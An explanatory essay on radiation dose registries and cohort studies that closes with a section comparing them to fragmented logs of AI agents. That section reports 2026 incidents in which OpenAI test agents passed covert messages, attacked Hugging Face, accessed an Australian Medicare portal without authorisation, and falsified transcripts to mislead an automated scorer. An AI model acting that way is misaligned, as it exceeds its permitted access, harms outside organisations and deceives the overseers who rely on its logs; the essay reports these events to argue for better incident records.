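Registries also sometimes record doses that are too high. Chinese laboratories are supposed to investigate a very high reading before reporting it as the worker's dose. Wang and colleagues found that these investigations took a long time, that employers often failed to return the forms, and that many laboratories then uploaded the unverified reading as final. The national registry therefore lists doses that some workers never received. In the United States, the NRC says that licensees' first estimates are often deliberately high, and that a dose reported as above the limit often turns out on review to have been within it.

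Three cases in Texas show how hard it can be to establish what happened. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre, describes the first in *Radiographer Overexposure*, an entry in its database of nuclear incidents. A radiographer's badge showed 123 mSv for May 2006. The laboratory noted that the exposure was not static, which suggests that someone was wearing the badge while moving. The employer replied that the man routinely left his badge in the work truck, so the badge had received the dose and he had not. The state did not accept this straight away and kept investigating. If he did routinely leave his badge in the truck, it would also have missed much of the dose he received in other months.

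Another radiographer's badge showed 67.3 mSv for October 2004. According to the Laka Foundation, he said he had dropped it near a device containing iridium-192 for between half an hour and an hour. This is physically possible, since an unshielded source of the strength described would give a badge about that dose in that time from one to two metres away. A person standing there would receive about the same dose, so the reading could also have come from a real exposure.

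In the third case, a radiographer's assistant had a recorded dose of 127.7 mSv for 2004, which neither the assistant nor the employer explained. The badge supplier reanalysed the result and concluded that it appeared to be accurate. The Laka Foundation reports that the assistant's blood test was normal, but this is weak evidence against the recorded dose, because a dose of that size spread over months is generally too low to change a blood count. None of the three accounts mentions a second employer.

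## What the added-up records show

Most dose records are less eventful than these three. American licensees send the NRC well over 100,000 a year, and the agency adds up each worker's doses before calculating its annual statistics. Its report for 2024 gives figures from before and after the addition, so readers can see how much it changes them.

### Records and people

Licensees sent in 133,240 records for 2024. A contractor who worked at five sites has five of them, and a plain count treats him as five people with small doses. To correct this, the NRC takes out all the itinerant workers' records and puts back one row for each person:

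133,240 records − 65,170 records + 22,509 people = 90,579 people

| 2024, all reporting licensees | Number | With a measurable dose | 20 to 30 mSv | Over 50 mSv | Average measurable dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, one row per record | 133,240 | 59,338 | 94 | 0 | 1.1 mSv |
| Itinerant workers, one row per record | 65,170 | 32,951 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 mSv |
| Itinerant workers, one row per person | 22,509 | 15,965 | 16 | 0 | 2.1 mSv |
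| All workers, one row per person | 90,579 | 42,352 | 105 | 0 | 1.6 mSv |

Itinerant workers are a quarter of the people but account for almost half of the records, about 2.9 each, and almost half of the collective dose. Half of their records show no measurable dose, but only 29 percent of the workers ended the year without one, because most of those who had no measurable dose at one site had one at another.

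Adding up records does not change the collective dose. It only divides the same dose among fewer people, so the average rises in proportion to the fall in numbers:

32,951 records / 15,965 people ≈ 2.06

Itinerant workers with a measurable dose therefore received an average of 2.1 mSv (0.21 rem), about twice the 1.0 mSv (0.10 rem) calculated from their separate records. The NRC sentence that gives these two averages puts the increase at 45 percent, which cannot be right. The averages for all workers, 0.11 and 0.16 rem, do differ by 45 percent, so the percentage probably came from the wrong rows.

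The same table has a second mistake. Its dose ranges for all workers leave out 11 records listed in the report's appendix, including three between 30 and 40 mSv at a company that makes radioactive products. With the missing records included, licensees reported 28 records of 30 mSv or more, not all of them for radiographers. Neither mistake affects the conclusion that nobody exceeded the limit.

Adding up the records matters most at power reactors, which reported 96 percent of the itinerant workers. These workers' average measurable dose is 0.99 mSv per record, compared with 0.86 mSv for people who worked at only one site. When each person's records are added together, the itinerant workers average 2.05 mSv, more than twice the single-site average. They make up 43 percent of the reactor workers with a measurable dose and received 64 percent of the collective dose. A manager who had only one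 plant's records could easily conclude that contractors and permanent staff run about the same risk.

The proportions were similar a year earlier. In 2023, according to the NRC, 22,171 of the 93,489 people monitored had records from two or more licensees.

### Totals that no single employer can see

Seven of the itinerant workers' records for 2024 had doses of 20 mSv or more. After each worker's records were added together, 18 workers had totals of 20 mSv or more. No total reached 40 mSv, so the seven records belonged to seven different people. The other 11 reached 20 mSv only through the sum of smaller doses, and none of their employers had a record that high for them.

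These 11 people were within the American limit, but in the European Union a total above 20 mSv would ordinarily have been a breach. Europe doesn't necessarily have a similar number of hidden breaches, because a European plant that checked the passbook would have stopped the worker before the limit. But the 11 were about one in 2,000 of the 22,509 itinerant workers, which gives some idea of how often such a check is needed.

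No one in 2024 had a record like that of the contractor in the earlier example, who received 48 mSv from four outages. The person with the year's highest total, 44.5 mSv, had worked for a single licensee.

### Reactor workers since 1994

The NRC has published both versions of the reactor figures for every year since 1994. The number of people with high totals used to be much larger.

| Year | Records of 20 mSv or more | People with totals of 20 mSv or more | People over 50 mSv | Records per person monitored |
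|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 130 | 730 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 2005 | 17 | 150 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2015 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 2024 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 1.50 |

In 1995, 730 reactor workers had total doses of at least 20 mSv, but about 600 of them reached that level only when the NRC combined their records from different plants. Two of the 730 had totals between 40 and 50 mSv, although no single record that year reached 40.

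Since then, the number of records per worker has risen, so adding them up matters more for working out an average dose. But the collective dose at reactors has fallen by about 77 percent, and few workers now come near any limit even when their records are added up. The NRC credits the fall to programmes to reduce exposure and the end of the extra work that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

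No reactor worker's total exceeded 50 mSv in any of the 31 years. This could mean that the check before each job works, since a plant that knows a contractor has already received 36 mSv will not give him another 20, or that hardly anyone would have reached 50 mSv even without a check. The statistics do not show which, because they record a worker whom a plant turned away at 45 mSv the same way as one who went home. Low doses are probably enough to explain the recent years. In 2024 only 57 of the 90,579 people in the whole registry received more than 25 mSv, and everyone else could have repeated the year's work without exceeding the annual limit. The check probably mattered more in 1995, when 135 reactor workers had totals of 30 mSv or more.

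### Doses above the limit

Licensees must tell the NRC immediately about an effective dose of 250 mSv or more, and the agency lists such cases in a yearly report to Congress. They must report a dose above 50 mSv within 24 hours of discovering it. In both cases they must also send a written report within 30 days. In 2024 the types of licensee that report to REIRS had no such events.

The rule depends on somebody discovering the excess. If it comes from two licensees that don't know about each other, the first real chance to discover it is the following year, when the NRC adds up the records. The agency names this as one of the purposes of REIRS.

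The NRC doesn't say how many employers the seven people with totals above 50 mSv since 2014 had, but the reactor tables narrow the possibilities. Two cases were in 2015, two in 2017, one in 2018 and two in 2020. In 2017 and 2020 no reactor worker's total from all plants reached 30 mSv, so the four people over the limit in those years must each have received more than 20 mSv at another type of licensee. In 2015 and 2018 no reactor total reached 40 mSv, so the other three must each have received more than 10 mSv elsewhere. Outage work alone therefore did not cause any of the seven cases. Itinerant workers are rare outside the reactors (about 820 people in 2024), so I expect most of the seven people each exceeded the limit at a single employer, though the figures don't prove it.

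The counts also change after publication, because reviews remove some events and the NRC adds events discovered late to the year they happened. Doses from states that license their own users are missing, as are doses workers received while not wearing a badge.

### Comparable figures elsewhere

Few countries publish the effect of adding up each worker's records as clearly as the United States. South Korea's registry combines each worker's reports, so its averages are already per worker. In the cohort that Park and colleagues studied, the average annual dose fell from 4.5 mSv in 1984 to 0.6 mSv in 2016. Since the late 1990s, fewer than 1 percent of workers in any year have received more than 20 mSv. Industrial radiographers had the highest average, 2.69 mSv a year, ahead of nuclear power workers at 1.56 mSv. Radiographers also rank above nuclear power workers in the American figures.

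Dedulle's *Occupational doses in Belgium* gives 2022 averages of 0.15 mSv per monitored worker and 0.44 mSv per worker with a measurable dose. Both are far below the American 1.6 mSv, but the Belgian registry covers medicine and transport as well as industry, so the difference could come from a different mix of jobs. Some of the Belgian data are also incomplete, and the figures do not separate workers with several employers from the rest. Dedulle, who works for the Belgian nuclear regulator, suggests comparing each worker's dose with those of peers. In some sectors a yearly dose of exactly zero is very unlikely, so this comparison might identify workers who had not worn their badges.

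### What a missing dose does to a risk estimate

Registries also supply doses for research on whether small exposures cause disease. Researchers follow a group of workers for decades, a design known as a cohort study, and test whether the death rate rises with recorded dose. They usually assume a straight line:

relative risk = 1 + β × D

D is the dose in sieverts (1 sievert is 1,000 mSv) and β is the excess relative risk per sievert. If β is 0.97, a worker with 100 mSv has a death rate 9.7 percent higher than that of a similar worker with no dose. The NRC's figure for cancer risk is equivalent to a β of about 0.25 at the average American's baseline risk.

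These effects are small, which makes the estimates sensitive to bad records. Among 5,000 cancer deaths in workers who averaged 20 mSv, a β of 0.97 implies that radiation caused about 95 of them, while a β of 0.58 implies about 57.

Missing doses can push β in either direction. Suppose 10,000 workers have no dose, 10,000 have 100 mSv each, and 1 percent of people die of the cancer in question without radiation. If the true β is 1, the first group has 100 deaths and the second has 110.

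| What the registry has recorded | Deaths among workers with a recorded zero | Deaths among workers with a recorded dose | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose | 100 of 10,000 | 110 of 10,000, at 100 mSv | 1.0 |
| Half of each exposed worker's dose | 100 of 10,000 | 110 of 10,000, at 50 mSv | 2.0 |
| The full dose for half of the exposed workers, and zero for the other half | 155 of 15,000 | 55 of 5,000, at 100 mSv | 0.65 |

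An employer missing from the registry tends to have the effect in the second row, because the worker's other doses are still recorded and the researcher attributes the same disease to a smaller dose. When hardly anyone wears their badge, the effect is closer to the third row, because exposed people are counted in the comparison group and raise its death rate. A registry may have both faults, and nobody can tell from the recorded doses alone which one has the larger effect.

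### The Canadian nuclear workers

The best-documented case of missing records affecting a major study comes from Canada. In *Risk of cancer after low doses of ionising radiation*, a project of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Cardis, Vrijheid and colleagues (2005) pooled data on nuclear workers from fifteen countries. The countries supplied records of almost 600,000 monitored workers, according to the National Academies' *Fifteen-Country Workers Study*, and the main analysis covered 407,391 people who had worked in the industry for at least a year. For all cancers except leukaemia, the excess relative risk was 0.97 per sievert, which was statistically significant and three times the estimate from survivors of the atomic bombings.

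Canada contributed only 4 percent of the workers and 204 of the 5,024 deaths, but it was the only country with a significantly raised risk when analyzed alone (β = 6.65). Leaving Canada out lowered the pooled estimate by 40 percent.

| Data in the 15-country analysis | Cancer deaths | β | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 countries | 5,024 | 0.97 | 0.27 to 1.80 |
| Without Canada | 4,820 | 0.58 | −0.10 to 1.39 |
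| Canada alone | 204 | 6.65 | 2.56 to 13.00 |

Earlier studies had not found such a risk in Canada. *A reanalysis of cancer mortality in Canadian nuclear workers (1956-1994)* (Zablotska, Lane and Thompson, 2014) lists the studies in order. Two from the 1990s covered workers at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which ran the country's nuclear research laboratories, and used doses that AECL supplied. Their estimates of β were 0.05 and 0.13. Later studies took the doses from the national registry, and their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 6.65. The studies covered different groups of workers, which could also explain the jump, but it was still a good reason to look at the registry.

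The CNSC, the Canadian nuclear regulator, met the parties involved in December 2005 and commissioned a review of the data. Its findings appear in CNSC's *Verifying Canadian Nuclear Energy Worker Radiation Risk* (2011) and, in more detail, in the article by Zablotska and colleagues. The reviewers reconstructed a list of 14,768 people whom AECL had monitored before 1981 and searched for them in the registry. They found three kinds of gap:

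- 2,871 people on the list had no matching record in the registry, although some had worked at AECL for up to 15 years. Nobody has established why.
- The registry had no entries for 5,336 workers in years between 1956 and 1970 when their dose had been zero, because AECL had not reported zeros.
- Some AECL doses from before 1969 were missing for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that workers can take in as water.

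A missing zero-dose record does not change a worker's total, but researchers counted yearly records to decide who had worked for at least a year. Someone who worked at AECL for ten years and had a measurable dose in only one could therefore look like a short-term employee. The 15-country study excluded 13,990 Canadians because they had a single yearly record. An earlier Canadian study had kept 6,546 of these people after monthly employment records from the plants showed that they had stayed longer.

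Zablotska and colleagues then repeated the analysis with corrected data on 45,316 workers and found that the risk was concentrated in one small group.

| Group | Workers | β for solid cancers | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECL workers who started in 1956–1964 | 3,088 | 7.87 | 1.88 to 19.5 |
| All other workers, at AECL and three power companies | 42,228 | −1.20 | below −1.47 to 2.39 |

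They concluded that AECL had most likely not transferred all its early dose records to the registry. The regulator went further, saying that it had no confidence in the AECL doses for those years and that the reanalysis "confirms" that other nuclear workers have no increased risk.

The second claim is stronger than the data support. The interval reaches 2.39 and includes zero, the estimate from atomic bomb survivors, and the 0.97 from the 15-country study. The data on the 42,228 workers therefore give no evidence of a risk, but they cannot rule out one of the size that regulators already assume. The article itself says the estimate is compatible with current protection standards.

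Missing doses also don't fully explain the high estimate for the early AECL workers. Suppose the true β is 0.58, as in the other 14 countries, and the registry holds the same fraction of everyone's true dose. To produce an estimate of 7.87, the registry would have to hold only about 7 percent of each dose. Even to produce the bottom of the confidence interval, it would have to hold only about 31 percent. Losses that large seem unlikely, particularly because the group's recorded doses were already higher than those of other workers. Chance probably contributed, as it easily can in a group of 3,088. The 2,871 people with no record could also have shifted the result up or down, depending on their doses and how many of them died of cancer.

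The regulator also argued for a data problem on the grounds that the early AECL workers died of cancer less often than the general population, which made a true increase in their risk seem doubtful. But Zablotska and colleagues found lower mortality in every group of Canadian nuclear workers. People fit enough to get and keep such jobs are usually healthier than average, and this "healthy worker effect" can hide an extra risk from radiation. The comparison with the public is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the dose records. It may also matter that the regulator commissioned the reanalysis and employed two of its three authors, although the work was peer reviewed and its methods are open to inspection.

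I think the missing records are real, since the reviewers found them by comparing lists of names, but their contribution to the high estimate is uncertain. In 2011, Health Canada agreed not to share the data on these workers for further research until someone had confirmed the data's quality. More than a decade later, a study of Ontario workers still excluded 3,181 people because they had once worked for AECL.

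Nobody can now measure the missing doses. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, an analysis of Britain's registry, starts no worker's follow-up before 1955 because of concerns about the reliability of earlier data. Korea's registry begins in 1984, so the dose totals of its oldest workers may be too low.

### More employers per worker in Britain

The Canadian gaps arose mostly within one organisation, but doses can also go missing from a worker's record when the worker moves between sites. Britain's National Registry for Radiation Workers, which exists to study health risks, asks employers for each worker's periods of employment, doses and identifying details. Its guidance page, *NRRW* (2026), explains that most radiation workers had only one radiation job in the industry's early days, but more now have several, either directly with site operators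 or through contracting companies. The guidance says it is very important that the registry receives all of a worker's doses, because missing ones would bias the risk estimates.

The American figures indicate how large this bias could be. Itinerant workers with a measurable dose in 2024 had on average about two records with a measurable dose. A study that had only one of these records per person would count roughly half of their true dose, and its β for this group would be about twice the true value. The error would be smaller for the whole workforce, but larger than itinerant workers' share of the workforce suggests, because they receive more dose than other reactor workers.

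The bias would also grow over time if contractors' doses went missing more often than those of permanent staff. The estimated risk per millisievert might then rise from one generation of workers to the next, even though only the completeness of the records had changed.

Large studies now depend on such registries and on employers' archives in several countries. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation*, by Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, covers 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, followed for a total of 10.7 million person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). It does not include Canada.

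### Dementia among Ontario's nuclear workers

Once a registry has added up the doses, researchers can link it to other records and study diseases that nobody had in mind when it began. *Exposure to protracted low-dose ionizing radiation and incident dementia* (Frangione, Colman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 60,874 people in Canada's registry who had worked at Ontario nuclear power plants in or after 1991, including their doses from earlier jobs. The researchers matched the workers to the province's health records by name, birth date, place of birth and sex. Ontario law lets the institute that holds the health records use them without asking each patient. By contrast, the Korean cohort enrolled only 20,608 of the 35,789 workers who answered its survey, after removing duplicates, people it could not identify and people who declined.

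The researchers counted someone as having dementia if the records showed any of the following:

- a hospital stay with a dementia diagnosis
- a prescription for a dementia drug
- three claims with a dementia diagnosis, at least 30 days apart, within two years

Earlier checks showed that this method finds about 79 percent of dementia cases in people aged 65 or over and rarely labels healthy people as ill. Nearly all previous studies had used death certificates, which often omit dementia.

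Between 1996 and 2022 the researchers found 476 cases of dementia. The average lifetime dose was 11.7 mSv. In the main analysis they stopped counting workers once their dose passed 100 mSv, which left 432 cases, and ignored any dose from the most recent ten years, since dementia develops slowly. The risk rose by 70 percent per 100 mSv, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 139 percent.

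The pattern behind this figure is odd for an effect of radiation.

| Cumulative dose, excluding the last ten years | Cases | Risk relative to workers with zero dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 mSv | 89 | 1.63 |
| 1 to 4.99 mSv | 56 | 1.51 |
| 5 to 9.99 mSv | 26 | 1.50 |
| 10 to 24.99 mSv | 32 | 1.24 |
| 25 to 49.99 mSv | 43 | 2.13 |
| 50 to 99.99 mSv | 26 | 1.50 |

Workers in the lowest group had received 0.34 mSv on average, about ten weeks of Canada's natural background radiation, yet their risk was 63 percent higher than for workers with zero dose. The study's straight-line estimate predicts an increase of about 0.2 percent at that dose. At higher doses, the risk goes up and down without a clear trend. This looks more like a difference between people with and without a recorded dose than an effect of the dose itself. The two groups may have had different jobs, for instance. The study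 had no data on each worker's education, smoking or other habits that affect dementia, and could adjust only for age, sex, calendar period and average neighbourhood income.

Because recent doses don't count, the zero group includes everyone during their first ten years of exposure, as well as people who never received a measurable dose. It accounts for 68 percent of the person-years. If the adjustment for age is slightly too coarse, some of the difference between younger and older workers could look like an effect of radiation.

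When the researchers included workers with up to 500 mSv, the estimate fell from 70 percent to 24 percent per 100 mSv, with an interval from 0.2 to 47 percent that barely excludes zero. If the risk rose in a straight line with dose, adding people with high doses should have made the estimate more precise without shrinking it so much. The true relationship may not be a straight line, as Frangione and colleagues suggest, but confounding would also explain the pattern.

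Nuclear workers had 20 percent less dementia than a matched sample of Ontario residents. The researchers attribute this to the healthy worker effect, and possibly to the education and training the jobs require. They therefore rely on comparing workers with different doses, as most researchers in the field do.

Other studies offer some support for the Ontario result. In *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*, Laurent, Samson and colleagues (2022) also found an association between dose and deaths from dementia, which they said other researchers should try to replicate before anyone relied on it. A review of eight studies, which Frangione and colleagues cite, estimated the increase at 11 percent per 100 mSv, much less than in Ontario. Among atomic bomb survivors, those with higher doses had slightly less dementia, though the difference could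 be due to chance. I would treat the Ontario result as a reason to study other registries with the same method, not yet as evidence that a few millisieverts cause dementia.

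## Who keeps the records of what an AI system does

A registry can add up a contractor's doses from four plants because all four records belong to one person, who can be in only one place at a time. Copies of an AI model, called instances, can work for many operators (the businesses and people who use the model) at once. Some instances only answer questions, while others work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps by browsing websites, running programs, sending messages or making payments. Operators can use the same model through its developer's own service, through a cloud company that hosts it, or by running a downloaded copy on their own machines. Each arrangement can produce logs, but nobody holds all the logs for one model.

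### Why separate logs can mislead

Online services usually set limits for each account. Suppose a public statistics site allows 1,000 requests a day per account, and forty operators use the same model to make 900 requests a day each. The site answers 36,000 requests a day from one model, though no account exceeds its limit.

Separate logs can also hide a fault. Suppose a model tries to enter a system it has no permission to use in one of every 10,000 tasks, on average. If forty operators each give it 5,000 tasks a month, the expected number of attempts is

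40 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 20 a month

or one every two months for each operator. The chance that an operator sees none in a given month is e^−0.5, about 61 percent. So about 24 operators see nothing, 12 see one attempt and four see more than one. An operator with a single blocked attempt in its log could reasonably put it down to a glitch. Someone with all forty logs would recognise a fault in the model and could warn the others.

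Who could do that counting depends on how the operators run the model. If half of them use the developer's service, the 20 attempts might divide like this:

| How operators run the model | Operators | Expected attempts a month | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 20 | 10 | The developer |
| Cloud host | 12 | 6 | The cloud host, if it keeps logs |
| Downloaded copy | 8 | 4 | Only the eight operators, each for itself |

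### What each party can log

A developer that runs the model on its own service receives every prompt and produces every output, so it can log both, along with the account, the time and the model version. It learns the result of an action only from what the operator's software reports back. If an agent makes a payment and the software doesn't report the result, the developer has a record of the instruction but not of the payment.

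A cloud host can log the same things for the models it hosts. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, does not keep full logs of prompts and outputs unless the customer turns logging on, and Amazon tells customers that the models' developers cannot see their data. This protects business secrets, but it also means a developer may not know what its own model does there.

The operator knows the most about its own instances, including what it asked them to do, which systems they could use and who approved the risky steps.

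A service that an AI agent uses, such as a bank or a government website, can log each request with its time, network address and any account used. But the service often cannot tell that the request came from an AI system, let alone which model made it or who operates it.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The hosting site can count downloads, but the model can then run without contacting its developer, and logs exist only if the operator keeps them. The operator can also delete them, or retrain the model and give it a new name. The only record outside the operator's control may then be held by the service the agent acted on. A radiography firm that doesn't report to REIRS must still keep dose records for a regulator to inspect, but most people running a downloaded model have no such duty.

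### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

Records can be hard to put together even when one company runs the model and owns the computers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

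Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company later recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation.

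OpenAI did not at first recognise the attacker as its own. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not immediately connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials, such as access keys, among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies used these shared details to join their records, much as a registry without a common number matches workers by name and birth date.

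OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were passing messages through the software store, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. So a single organisation had the records of all these events and still treated them separately.

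Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and worked from what the company gave them:

- a copy of the message store, taken on 20 July, from which they extracted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent

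OpenAI had chosen its first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, so OpenAI searched for the name of the message store and provided 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. Both searches could have missed an agent that took part only through another channel. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages the agents sent through the store's software in that period. METR considers this plausible but did not check it carefully.

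The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR used AI agents to analyse them. It warns that these agents were often unreliable.

Some of the records were false. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so some developed a way to make a transcript show a different result from the one a command had produced. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

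OpenAI is more reassuring, and says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after it was written. An unaltered log can still be wrong if the agent falsified the result before the system recorded it. Similarly, the lead covers at Fukushima kept some radiation from reaching the dosimeters, so the readings were too low.

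### The Australian Medicare portal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of earlier training and testing to find other organisations its agents had affected. It found activity on four Australian government websites in June. The most serious case involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

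| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning (18 June in UTC) | An OpenAI agent retrieves non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the case | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

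OpenAI had to search billions of agent runs to find the case, which took up some of the first 54 days. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and its email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access.

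The agency therefore depended on OpenAI for its first account of what had happened, and that account changed. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In both accounts, OpenAI says the agent did not access individual patient records.

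Each of the four government bodies could have known only about its own site. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had first failed to get non-public data from another of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Even if the institute had noticed, a warning to Services Australia would have helped only if it had arrived almost at once. A radiation worker's next plant has days or weeks to check the past dose in the worker's passbook, but an agent can go from one site to another in seconds.

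OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors its tests in real time and had reported a later case to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that cites the BBC, describes the hearing. Dave Orr of Anthropic, another AI developer, told the hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar access to Australian government sites and found none. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic was searching its own records.

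Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct events without the developer's help. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to a research task on a little-used German-language wiki. The researchers who found the posts believe this case is separate from the Hugging Face attack. They could read almost all the posts because the wiki saves old versions of its pages. It saves only edits longer than 64 characters, so a few deleted pages are lost. Like a dose registry's recording level, this rule can discard small entries that might matter together. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but the company holds the records of their reasoning.

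The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already counted 44 incidents in May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is one of the few totals that cover several developers, but it depended on companies volunteering information and counts only incidents, not everything their agents did.

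### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on logging, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works.
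- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 gives operators, which the Act calls deployers, the same duty for the logs under their own control.

Suppose 200 companies use one recruitment system on their own computers. The provider may have no logs under its control, in which case the record of what the system did is split among the 200 companies. National authorities can demand logs, but neither the provider nor the operators routinely send them to a central body. The articles also don't require the operators to use a common identifier that would let anyone link the logs.

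The NRC's dose records are permanent, while companies are required to keep AI logs for only six months. At the end of December, a company that keeps only the required minimum has logs going back to about the beginning of July. Nobody could calculate a total for the year from them unless someone had added up the first half before deleting those logs.

The Act also sets up a public EU database, under Article 71, in which providers must register most types of high-risk system. Each entry includes details such as the provider's name, the system's purpose and where it is on sale. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. The database is closer to a list of licensed X-ray machines than to a dose registry, because its entries do not record what a system has done.

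The logging duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force that July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even after that, these duties would probably not cover cases like those of June and July 2026, because OpenAI was training and testing models at the time, and the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Those rules cover incidents a developer has already recognised as serious, so they would not help anyone notice a pattern in many small ones.

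Australia has no equivalent law. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon told the October hearing that he supports mandatory incident reporting.

### Identifiers for agents

Someone must know which records belong to an agent before they can add up its actions. In May and June 2026 many of OpenAI's agents used one shared credential for the software store, so an entry under that credential did not show which agent had acted. The agents in the July incident chose their own names on the message board. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a second agent with the same task took a name that also began with PHASEONE. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the second agent's.

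*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate, whom to investigate after an incident or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper suggests that identifiers would be most useful where AI systems make payments or contact people. They would help trace a single event but be less useful for a yearly total, because each new session gets a new identifier, as if a radiation worker received a new registry number every morning. To produce a total, the developer or operator would have to keep a list that links the sessions.

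*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan and with some of the same coauthors, includes identifiers in a larger set of shared tools. One of these tools, identity binding, links an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. If every service recorded that identity, someone could add up an operator's actions across several models and platforms. But if forty operators used the same faulty model, the records wouldn't show that connection unless the services also recorded which model each operator used.

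Standards bodies are working on narrower problems. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites with a cryptographic key. OpenAI adopted this kind of signature for ChatGPT's agent in 2025. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request comes from OpenAI's service and to count such requests, but not to identify the customer behind each one.

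In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organisations can identify their agents, limit what each one may do, and link its actions to the person who authorised them. The approach would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user within set permissions without knowing the user's password. The paper mainly covers agents inside an organisation, where one employer controls both the agents and the systems they use. A company could use this approach to add up its own agents' actions, but not the actions of agents running the same model elsewhere.

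| Identifier | What it attaches to | What someone could add up with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account at one service | One customer of that service | That customer's actions there |
| Signature on web requests | The company that runs the agent service | All requests from that company to one site |
| Instance identifier | One running copy | One session's actions; more if someone links the sessions |
| Identity binding | The responsible person or company | An operator's actions across models and services, if all of them record it |
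| Model name and version | Every copy of that version | Actions for all operators, if every service records it |

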